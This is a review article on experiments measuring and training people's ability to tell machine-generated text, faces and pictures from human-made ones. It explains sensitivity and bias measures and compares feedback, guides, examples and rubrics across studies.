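# Training people to tell machine-generated text and images from human ones

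## What the judges are asked to do, how they are scored, and how they do untrained

Since about 2020, computer programs have produced text and pictures that many people mistake for human writing and real photographs. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well people can tell the difference, and a smaller group has tried to train people to do it better. Some of the motives are practical, since fraudsters put synthetic faces on fake profiles, and teachers, editors and admissions committees want to know who wrote what they are reading. The subject also matters to AI safety because people who oversee AI systems may have to notice subtle flaws in the work of machines more capable than themselves. Telling machine-made items from human ones is a related skill that researchers have already tried to teach in controlled experiments.

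The text in these experiments comes from large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, which generate text one word fragment at a time. The pictures come mostly from two types of image generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one network to make images and another to distinguish them from real photographs, until the second no longer can. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Generators change from year to year, so a finding about human ability applies primarily to the generator tested.

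### The two tasks

Most experiments show one item at a time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, for instance, Pavão (2025) showed website visitors 20 pictures in turn and had them answer "Real" or "AI" to each.

In the other common design, judges see two items and are told that exactly one came from a machine. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave people a short story involving deception, irony or a misunderstanding, along with two written responses, one from a person and one from a GPT model. On some trials people had to pick the machine's response, and on others the human's.

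Judging a pair is easier than judging a single item, because the judge has two pieces of evidence instead of one and cannot rely on general suspicion when "both are fake" is not an available answer. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone who gets 69% right on single items should get about 76% right on pairs with the same skill, so percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable.

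Nearly all of these experiments also warn people that some items are machine-made, and the warning may improve their accuracy considerably. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviews 30 recent studies, including one on chat conversations. In that study, women who knew their partner might be an AI identified the partner correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for women who did not know. The study had only 21 participants, but Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, make the same point about the whole literature. They argue that nothing in ordinary life prompts people to be suspicious, so people may notice much less than they do in an experiment.

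### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor guide to whether training has worked because it mixes a judge's ability to tell the two classes apart with their readiness to say "machine". Someone who leaves a course convinced that fakes are everywhere will catch more fakes but also accuse more human writers.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, keeps the two apart. It needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of machine-made items that the judge calls machine-made. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made or real items that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. From these, researchers compute sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion, c:

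d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. (Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would give infinite values, and researchers usually apply a small correction to avoid them.)

The formulas assume that every item gives the judge some impression of how machine-like it is. Impressions of machine-made items form one bell curve, impressions of human-made items form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. A d′ of zero means the judge performs at chance, and a negative d′ means the judge separates the classes but swaps the labels. The criterion, c, is the point at which the judge starts to say "machine", measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A judge with a negative c leans towards "machine",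 and one with a positive c leans towards "human".

Take an invented trainee who sits a test before and after a course:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| c | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Accuracy if half the items are fake | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if four in five items are fake | 54% | 66% |

The trainee now catches 70% of the fakes, up from 50%, but d′ has not changed, because the trainee has only become more willing to call items fake. The course organisers could still truthfully advertise the higher catch rate as a large gain. On a balanced test, each extra fake caught is offset by an extra real item wrongly called fake, so overall accuracy stays at 60%. On a test made up mostly of fakes, accuracy rises by 12 points even though the trainee is no better at telling fakes from real items.

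Bias can also hide real skill. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI models portraits that people had already judged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a d′ of 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for adults in their twenties. Yet with real and fake portraits weighted equally, the model's accuracy was 88.6% and the adults' was 88.5%. The model caught every fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake (c = −0.97). An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would have scored about 96%.

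Papers differ in which answer they treat as the signal the judge is trying to detect. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, use "AI", as the formulas above do, while Ivory and colleagues use "real". The swap leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so Ivory and colleagues' value of −0.24 for faces means a lean towards "real" and would be +0.24 in this report's convention. In the paired task, c measures only a preference for the first or the second position.

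### Kinds of training

The simplest training is feedback alone. The trainee judges an item, learns at once whether the answer was right, and goes on to the next. Trainers can also give people a written list of cues, which are properties that are more common in machine-made items than in human ones, or the reverse. They can show labelled examples and let people draw their own conclusions. With images, they can point out artefacts, the visible errors that a generator leaves behind, such as a malformed tooth or an odd earring.

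The most recent approach, in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), trains people to use their global impressions of a face instead of looking for errors. The qualities they judge include symmetry, proportion and attractiveness, according to *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), an announcement from the Australian National University, where Dawel works. One reason the announcement gives for not relying on artefacts is that a fraudster can discard any picture with an obvious flaw.

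In practice, courses often combine these elements. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), an expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns in seven real and 50 AI-generated images, combining labelled examples with commentary on cues. The same paper describes earlier visual training that helped people catch deepfakes but not recognise real images as real. Improvement on only one class is a reason to check the false-alarm rate.

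People who expect feedback to work without explanation usually cite chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex. According to an often repeated account, they learned by guessing and being corrected, without ever hearing a rule. If machine-made text differs from human text in many faint ways that nobody can list, practice with correction might teach what a written guide could not.

### Untrained readers of text

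The best-known baseline for text comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023). In six experiments, 4,600 people judged self-descriptions of the kind written by Airbnb hosts, freelancers on Guru.com and daters on OkCupid. Half of the profiles in the main experiments were machine-written. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) generated those for hosts, and its GPT-3 (2020) generated the rest. The researchers had further trained both models on tens of thousands of real profiles from the same sites so that they would imitate the human writing in the comparison.

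People got between 50% and 52% right in the three main experiments. A bonus payment for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling people after each answer whether they were right. No demographic group did better than the rest.

Different readers still agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random and seem to have shared some rules of thumb. To identify these rules, Jakesch and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the profiles, one predicting which profiles readers suspected and one predicting which profiles really came from a machine. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the feature went with "AI" and a value below 1 means that it went with "human".

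| Feature of the profile | Readers' suspicion | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Conversational words | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare pairs of words | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |

Readers correctly associated nonsense and repetition with machines and conversational words with people, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They also took grammatical mistakes, rare pairs of words and long words as signs of a machine, when all three were more common in human profiles. They took use of the first person and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though neither reliably indicated whether a person or a machine had written the profile.

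People could have done slightly better with these profiles. The researchers had 1,300 other people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A crude rule that flagged a profile as machine-generated when at least one in three of these people found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. People asked directly who wrote the profile were right only 51.7% of the time, because the bad rules they used cancelled out the useful clues.

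Bad rules that many people share are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used them to select machine-generated profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a more recent study of news, reaches a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. It collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments written by people or by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). People rated each fragment on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating was about the same for human and machine fragments (p = 0.38), and no single model stood out.

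About 98% of the fragments in this study were machine-generated. If the judgments followed the same proportions, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely or to rule out a moderate difference. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five fragments, there should be more than 5,000 judgments, over twice the stated total. The study is therefore weak evidence that people cannot recognise text from GPT-4o.

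Other evidence suggests untrained readers sometimes perform well above chance. More than 3,800 people took the paired task of Zhao and colleagues. Sensitivity against GPT-4 was 1.36 when they looked for the machine's response and 1.10 when they looked for the human's. GPT-4's responses were longer than people's and had fewer typing errors, and readers relied heavily on length. Nobody had tuned the model to pass for an ordinary participant, and a difference in length is easy to see when comparing two responses to the same story. Against GPT-5, whose responses were much closer to human length, sensitivity dropped to 0.77 and 0.27, respectively.

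A judge might fail in this way because the text carries no information about its source, in which case no training could help, or because the judge isn't using the information that is there. Zhao and colleagues designed their study to separate these two explanations. They fitted a simple statistical model to a dozen measurable features, such as length, typing errors, redundancy and punctuation. The model separated human responses from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5 also did well as a judge, with a d′ of about 2 in both versions of the task. The cues were therefore somewhat scarcer in GPT-5's responses than in GPT-4's, but most of the cues people missed were still present.

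Longer documents are easier to identify as human or machine-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked AI models whether a person or a machine had written a document, with no examples to learn from. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised all of the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones. On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one human document out of 9,687. Current models' prose therefore contains plenty of evidence of its origin. But these documents averaged about 750 words, while the profiles in the experiments of Jakesch and colleagues had only 30 to 90, which gives even a skilled reader much less evidence.

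### Untrained viewers of faces and pictures

With faces, untrained people can do worse than chance. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 White American adults 100 faces each, half real photographs and half made by StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020. All the faces were White, and the synthetic ones had passed a check for obvious artefacts. Participants called 65.9% of the synthetic faces human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Mean d′ was −0.49, which means that participants detected a difference between the two kinds of face but misjudged which kind was human. Miller and colleagues call this AI hyperrealism.

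A reanalysis of data that Nightingale and Farid published in 2022 found the same effect for White faces, with a d′ of −0.59. It found no such effect for non-White faces. Viewers called 50.5% of the synthetic non-White faces, which came from the same generator, and 51.3% of the real ones human.

The proposed explanation draws on face-space, a theory of face perception in which the mind represents each face as a point in a many-dimensional space, with the average face at the centre. Ordinary faces cluster near the centre and distinctive ones lie further out. A generator learns the most common statistical properties of its training photographs, so its faces should cluster even closer to the centre than real ones do. This effect should be strongest for White faces, because about 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training data were White. Faces near the average tend to look familiar and well proportioned,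 which viewers may take as signs of a real person.

To test this, Miller and colleagues had 610 new participants rate the same faces on 14 attributes, without telling them that any were synthetic. The participants did rate the synthetic faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable, and also as better proportioned. Comparing these ratings with the earlier judgments showed that the earlier viewers had taken good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a human face, when in this set they were signs of a synthetic one. Those viewers had used attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly, but these had less influence on their judgments. Averageness did not affect their judgments, although it did distinguish the two kinds of face.

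A machine-learning classifier given only the human ratings distinguished real faces from synthetic ones with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that people can see the difference, but weaker evidence of how well one person could do, because the classifier used 14 attributes, each averaged over roughly 20 raters, and averaging removes much of the noise in one person's ratings. The best individual in the first experiment reached 80%. People who made more errors on the synthetic faces were more confident about them, so confidence did not help identify the better judges.

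PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* describes a study that supports the averageness account with a different method. The researchers passed faces through neural networks trained to recognise identities, and the synthetic faces lay overwhelmingly closer to the centre of the resulting space.

Ivory and colleagues, by contrast, found no hyperrealism. They showed faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each to 172 young adults who had first seen a few labelled examples and done three practice trials. Accuracy was 65.5% and d′ was 0.85. Participants judged about 57% of the synthetic faces and about 26% of the real ones to be synthetic. They also rated the synthetic faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues had found. The two studies' faces differed in ethnic mix, and Ivory's were mostly non-White.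 That difference cannot fully explain the results, because viewers of non-White StyleGAN2 faces had performed at chance and Ivory's participants were clearly above it.

Sulimani and colleagues also found that people performed above chance, with about 65% accuracy for real and synthetic faces alike and a criterion almost exactly at zero. They took their synthetic faces from a commercial site, Generated Photos, converted every picture to greyscale and cropped out the hair, so background errors cannot explain the result. But their 54 participants had already seen each face in two earlier parts of the experiment. On present evidence, AI hyperrealism is a solid finding for White faces from one GAN, but not for synthetic faces in general.

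Results are still mixed with newer generators. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. After four practice trials with feedback, people got 85.2% of 20 portraits right. Kim and colleagues, using the same experiment, reported accuracy of about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties, with almost no bias at any age. Many participants mentioned skin texture or a painting-like look, and among mobile phone users, those who did scored a few points higher.

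Pavão's experiment, from the same year, had a very different result. In 233 sessions, 165 people judged real photographs and Midjourney v7 pictures of men and women, with an accuracy of 53.8%. They correctly identified 55.8% of the real photographs and 51.8% of the synthetic pictures, a d′ of roughly 0.2.

Selection probably accounts for much of the gap. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, because people who post such pictures do the same. Kim and Kim asked each generator to re-create a given photograph. But the generators and the real photographs also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Accuracy on individual pictures in Pavão's set ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different choice of pictures could have raised or lowered the average considerably. Familiarity with the person may matter too. *AI-generated images of familiar faces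 are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that viewers failed to tell real from generated in another set of images from OpenAI's tools, which showed faces they already knew.

### The spread across media

Pooling many experiments evens out such choices, but it mixes old generators with new ones. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%). Ramos, whose review covers work published in 2025 and 2026, considered the studies too different to average, so he counted how many accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%.

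| Medium | Pooled accuracy in the 2024 meta-analysis (95% interval) | Estimates clearly above 50% in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and other audio | 62.1% (38.2–83.2) | 3 of 3 |
| Video | 57.3% (47.8–66.6) | none included |
| Images | 53.2% (42.1–64.6) | 3 of 7 |
| Text | 52.0% (37.4–65.9) | 2 of 24 |

The order is the same in both, with voices easiest and text hardest, but the intervals in the meta-analysis overlap so much that it gives little support to any ranking. Voices may not be the easiest, since Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on faces and on cloned voices from the company ElevenLabs and found the voices much harder, at 54%.

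When Diel and colleagues pooled odds ratios instead of accuracy scores, the result corresponded to a detection rate of 39%, which is below chance. For still faces alone, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found a rate of 56.1%, reliably above chance. People were right more often about real faces than about fake ones, as one would expect if they lean towards answering "real". Training could therefore raise the detection of fakes merely by making people less trusting.

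Accuracy in the individual studies reviewed by Ramos ranges from 28% to 100%. Both extremes come from small samples, one of 20 language instructors judging translations into Arabic and the other of two expert critics judging poems. His count of text studies in which people beat chance is also too low, because he computed each confidence interval from the number of raters and ignored how many items each rater judged. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but his method doesn't count this result as better than chance because there were only two raters.

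## Experiments that trained people on text

### Instructions and worked examples

Researchers who build language models often pay people online to rate how human the output looks, but the ratings mean little if the raters cannot recognise machine-made text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether a few minutes of training would help. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each judged five passages of a little over 100 words from stories, local news and recipes, half written by people and half by GPT-3. Untrained workers got 49.9% right, compared with 57.9% when the machine-made passages came from the older GPT-2.

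The researchers then trained new workers, 130 for each combination of genre and method, before giving them the same test. Some got written instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Others worked through three example passages, guessing the source of each and then seeing the right answer and a short explanation of the clues. A final group saw each example next to a passage of the opposite kind that began from the same prompt, and had to pick out the machine-generated one. They got the same explanations as the second group.

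| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | All genres | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Comparisons | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 |

The false-alarm rates and d′ are approximate. They follow from the published hit rates and from the share of passages that workers called human.

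Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain over no training, and only with the three genres pooled. Most of the gain came from stories, where accuracy rose by 8.6 points, compared with 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples overturned a belief that machines cannot write anything creative. In a sample of the reasons workers gave, the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33% with the examples, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. This shift made sense because GPT-3 wrote fluently and its mistakes were mostly in content.

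The results don't show that examples teach better than comparisons. Each training method yielded about 1,950 judgments, so a gap of two or three points between two methods could be chance. The instructions may have had little effect only because workers could skip them, whereas they had to answer the practice questions.

The false-alarm rates do suggest a difference between examples and comparisons, though. Both raised the hit rate by about 14 points. With examples, the false-alarm rate rose by only 4 points, so discrimination improved somewhat, from a d′ of zero to about 0.27. With comparisons, it rose by 10 points, so most of the extra hits came from greater suspicion. Training also made people more confident. After examples, the share of answers marked "definitely" rose from 50% to 65%, a much larger increase than the one in accuracy.

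### Practice, incentives and a guide

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gave people far more practice than three examples. It turned the task into a game, which 241 students of artificial intelligence at the University of Pennsylvania played for 90 rounds on average.

Each round begins with a sentence by a human author, followed by up to nine more, one at a time. At some point a language model, usually a version of GPT-2, takes over and writes the rest. In about a tenth of rounds, a human wrote every sentence. The player stops at the first sentence that looks machine-written, and the game then reveals who wrote each sentence. Players score 5 points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they are late, and nothing for stopping too early.

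Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 out of 5 points a round, compared with 1.31 for random guessing. To see how hard the game was, the researchers included rounds in which one news story switched to a completely different one. Players averaged only 2.75 points in those rounds, so even an expert has little room to score well.

The students came from two sections of the course, Group A and Group B. Group A got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour of play. Group B got a detailed guide with a list of typical machine errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls, and earned credit in proportion to points. Scores rose with practice in Group B (the correlation between rounds played and score was 0.42) but not in Group A (−0.06).

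This may be good news for training, but its cause is unclear. The experiment introduced the incentive and the guide together, so it cannot separate their effects. Group B also played far more rounds, 148 per person against 46. The students with a reason to continue may have been the better ones, which would raise the later scores even if nobody learned. Over the whole experiment, the two groups scored similarly, at 2.13 and 1.97 points. Dugan and colleagues put some weight on their exit survey, in which having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer. But the relationship was weak, and students who read guides probably also try harder.

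The students in Group A did not improve at this game with feedback alone, even though they saw the correct answer after every round and played 46 rounds on average.

The incentives also led some players to answer "all human" repeatedly. Late guesses lose points gradually but early ones lose them all, so a player who always gives this answer earns about 1.5 points a round, more than a random guesser, and never has to give a reason. The researchers removed every run of five or more identical answers, a total of 3,694 answers from 61 players.

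Players' scores differed a lot. Among those who finished at least 20 rounds, a few averaged more than 3.8 points, which an average player would rarely manage by luck. The best tenth also agreed with one another more than the rest did, so they had probably found some of the same cues. These may have included failures of common sense, irrelevant sentences and contradictions, since answers that cited such problems earned about 2.5 points, while answers that cited bad grammar earned 1.8. For example, a machine probably wrote a recipe step that adds cream when the ingredients include none.

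GPT-2 made mistakes of this kind often enough for a guide to list them. In a later round with GPT-3, players' scores did not differ significantly from those with GPT-2. However, Dugan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the game, which shows players only one new sentence at a time and needs a great many rounds to reveal a difference between good models.

### Correction without explanation

A guide helps only if its author knows what to put in it, whereas feedback alone might let learners find the cues themselves.

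Jakesch and colleagues tested this in the last of their three main experiments and found that feedback helped people very little, if at all. A thousand people each judged 12 freelancers' profiles of 60 to 90 words, and half of them were told after each judgment whether they were right. They judged 51.2% of the profiles correctly. In a statistical model that allowed for age, education and other differences, feedback multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11). For someone who starts at 50% accuracy, that is a gain of about one percentage point, and the interval excludes an average gain of more than about 2.6 points.

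Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They used a collection of Czech texts ranging from fiction and blogs to transcribed speech. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text, asked it to continue in the same style, and took a passage of about 100 words from the continuation. They paired this with a human passage from later in the original text. This produced 672 pairs of passages closely matched in topic and genre.

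The participants were 254 native speakers of Czech. Their average age was 24, and most had university degrees. They saw each pair of passages side by side and said which was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seventeen randomly chosen pairs counted towards the result, and three more were used to check that people were paying attention. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. After each answer, people in the feedback group saw whether they were right, with both passages labelled. People in the other group saw only their total at the end. Neither group got advice about what to look for.

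People were right 65.1% of the time with feedback (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%) and 55.4% of the time without it (52.0% to 58.7%). Because they judged passages in pairs, a greater tendency to suspect machine text cannot explain the difference. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. The same sensitivity would give roughly 61% and 54% accuracy on single passages, a smaller gain than the raw percentages suggest.

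If learning caused the gap, the feedback group should have improved as it went along, and it did. Milička and colleagues estimated the improvement at 0.053 in log-odds per trial (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.079). The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding 0.053 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.054. How much this adds in percentage points depends on where a person starts. For someone who starts at 55%, it works out as follows:

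| Pair | At 0.053 per trial | At the low end, 0.027 | At the high end, 0.079 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5th | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| 9th | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| 13th | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| 17th | 74% | 65% | 81% |

The middle estimate averages about 65% over the 17 pairs, matching the feedback group's score, so 55% is a reasonable guess at the group's starting accuracy. The conversion is still rough because the estimate comes from a model that also adjusts for confidence, readability, education and many other factors. In the group without feedback, the slope was slightly negative (−0.012) and not distinguishable from zero. The two slopes differ by nearly four times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

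The shape of the learning curve is much less certain than its direction. Each point averages about 127 right-or-wrong answers, which gives a margin of error of around 8 percentage points either way, so the plotted curve is jagged. Accuracy in the feedback group seemed to rise steeply after the first trial, but Milička and colleagues warn that this could be noise. The feedback group was, however, consistently ahead in the second half. The model assumes steady improvement in log-odds, but people may instead have learned one useful thing early and then stopped improving. These possibilities are hard to distinguish from the data. There was no later test without feedback, so nobody knows whether the skill lasted until the next day.

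### Confidence and false assumptions

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident, with average ratings of 4.2 on a seven-point scale with feedback and 4.3 without. But people without feedback were wrong more often the more confident they were. Each additional point of confidence lowered their log-odds of a correct answer by 0.137 (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.231). On that estimate, a person who was right 65% of the time at the lowest level of confidence would be right only about 45% of the time at the highest. People without feedback did in fact score below chance when they rated their confidence at 7.

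In the feedback group, by contrast, the relation between confidence and accuracy was positive, at +0.089 per step, though the confidence interval (−0.012 to 0.190) just includes zero. The difference between the groups is about three times its standard error. Feedback therefore seems to have removed the tendency to be wrong when certain. It is less clear whether feedback also made confidence a useful guide to accuracy, even though the paper's abstract reports a significant improvement in calibration.

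Participants were wrong more than half the time when they were certain, so they must have been following a misleading rule. Their answers about readability suggest one such rule. They tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was the human one, but they found the human passage easier in only about 30% of pairs. Someone who always followed this rule would have been right about 30% of the time, while always choosing the harder passage would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average.

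Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed easier to read as when GPT-4o's did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. Rough estimates from these ratios and each group's overall accuracy suggest that both groups were right more than 80% of the time when the human passage seemed easier. When the machine's passage seemed easier, people without feedback were right about 43% of the time and people with feedback about 58%. Almost all the benefit of feedback therefore came from the pairs in which the false rule misled people. A few participants without feedback were wrong on nearly every pair, presumably because they never had a reason to drop a bad strategy. There was no such cluster in the feedback group.

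Milička and colleagues make a similar claim about style, on weaker evidence. They scored each passage on eight dimensions that linguists use to describe varieties of Czech, and tested whether a difference between the two passages on each dimension made people more likely to answer correctly. Without feedback, people did better when GPT-4o's passage was more static (heavier on nouns than verbs), more formal and prepared, more cohesive, or spread over more themes than the human one. These participants seem to have expected machines to write like officials or scientists. With feedback, none of these four differences had a statistically significant effect, and Milička and colleagues conclude that people had stopped treating the stereotype as decisive.

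But an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. The estimate for formality was nearly the same without feedback (0.33) as with it (0.28). The estimate for static style fell from 0.30 to 0.08, a larger change but still within the range of chance. How general or specific a passage was reached significance in the feedback group (p = 0.044), but with eight dimensions tested, at least one such result would occur by chance about a third of the time. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that feedback weakened the belief that readable text is human, but only slight evidence that it changed people's assumptions about style.

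In the group without feedback, people who agreed beforehand that AI produces grammatical text did better. How often people used AI made no difference in either group.

Readers also make confident mistakes outside Czech. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people judged posts, some of which had been edited by models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They recognised 43.0% of the edited posts and 67.3% of the untouched ones. They called 10.6% of the edited posts "definitely human" and 5.1% of the untouched posts "definitely AI". Some of that gap reflects a habit of answering "human", but trainers would most want to correct these confident errors because a reader who is certain has little reason to check.

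### Rubrics and brief lessons

*From Intuition to Expertise* (Park and Han, 2026) reports the largest improvement on record, though it tested only three people. The three, all students of Korean language and literature, first judged 30 essays at school level, and their majority vote was right on 18 (60%). The researchers then revealed the sources, and the students helped design a scoring sheet based on national writing standards and the mistakes they had just made. The sheet covers criteria such as quality of evidence, word choice, punctuation and originality. Using it on 30 new essays, the majority was right on 27. The researchers revealed the answers again, and the majority was then right on all ten essays in a final set at elementary-school level.

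In every round, four out of five essays were machine-made, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 80%. The students saw the labels after the first round and could have worked out this proportion. They scored only 60% in the first round because they were reluctant to call an essay machine-made. They identified 12 of the 24 machine-made essays and mislabelled none of the six human ones. In the second round they identified 22 and mislabelled one human essay.

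With the usual correction for extreme rates, d′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.1, while the criterion moved from +0.7 to −0.2, so much of the improvement came from the students' greater readiness to say "machine". If they had mislabelled one more human text in the second round, most of the gain in d′ would have disappeared. No other group practised without the scoring sheet, so even a real gain could have come from seeing the answers rather than from using the sheet. Park and Han report that the students agreed with one another far more by the end, but that could reflect a shared bias rather than a shared skill.

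Shorter lessons have produced weaker results. In *Can postgraduate translation students identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell briefly taught 23 students about the oddities typical of machine-generated text, then had them rate excerpts of Italian prose. On average they struggled, and only two did notably well. Because all 23 had the lesson, there was no untrained group to compare them with, so the lesson may have helped a little or not at all.

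Repeating the task may not help much either. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 8,000 judgments by 214 people, about 37 each, on texts from ten genres. Accuracy was about 59%, and the researchers describe the learning effect, of 0.1% to 0.2%, as practically negligible. Participants could justify their answers by choosing from a list of descriptors, such as monotony or lack of coherence, but having the list available made very little difference to accuracy.

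The newer training studies did not use the newest models. Park and Han used GPT-4o and three open models from 2024 or earlier, and every machine-made text in the four controlled experiments above is at least as old. It is not yet known how well feedback would work on text from a 2026 model. In the paired study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 matched human length more closely, which suggests that at least some of the easy cues are disappearing.

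### Whether the experiments conflict

Feedback appeared to have no effect in Jakesch and colleagues' research but to work in Milička and colleagues' research. The experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

| Experiment | Machine-made text | Task | Judgments with feedback, per person | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, examples | GPT-3, over 100 words | Single passages | 3, before the test | Explanations | 50% to 55% |
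| Dugan and colleagues, Group A | Mostly GPT-2, up to nine sentences | Find the boundary | About 46 | None | No improvement |
| Dugan and colleagues, Group B | The same | Find the boundary | About 148 | Guide, credit for points | Scores rose with practice |
| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-3 tuned on real profiles, 60–90 words | Single profiles | 12 | None | No clear gain |
| Milička and colleagues | GPT-4o, about 100 words | Pairs | 17, plus 3 checks | None | 65% against 55% without feedback |

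The number of trials explains only part of the gap. If the American participants had started at 50% and learned at the Czech rate, they would have averaged about 57% over 12 pairs, which corresponds to about 55% on single texts. The confidence interval reported by Jakesch and colleagues is entirely below 53%. So the Czech participants learned faster, even after allowing for the shorter session and the easier format.

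Besides being easier to judge, pairs may be better for learning. When two passages on the same subject appear side by side with their labels, the differences are easy to see. A person who learns only that a single profile was machine-made has to guess which of its many features were signs of that. In Clark and colleagues' study, training with comparisons worked no better than training with single examples. But the study used only three pairs and then tested people on single passages, so it was hardly a fair test.

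How the text was generated probably matters more. Jakesch and colleagues trained their model further on real profiles, which removed many of the differences a learner could have found, and even someone who applied their simple rule about nonsense and repetition perfectly would have gained little. GPT-4o was given only a prompt and 500 words to imitate, and its text differed from the human text in readability enough to give 70% accuracy on pairs. Most people also took that difference as a sign of the wrong source. These conditions favour feedback, because learners only have to notice that a cue they already use keeps failing, not discover a new one.

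Language could have contributed. Milička and colleagues chose Czech partly because models are trained on much less Czech than English, which might make their Czech easier to recognise. But nobody has run the same feedback experiment in two languages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages, so the right judges can be highly accurate in many of them. The judges may matter more than the language, since Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that frequent users of language models do very well at the task without any training.

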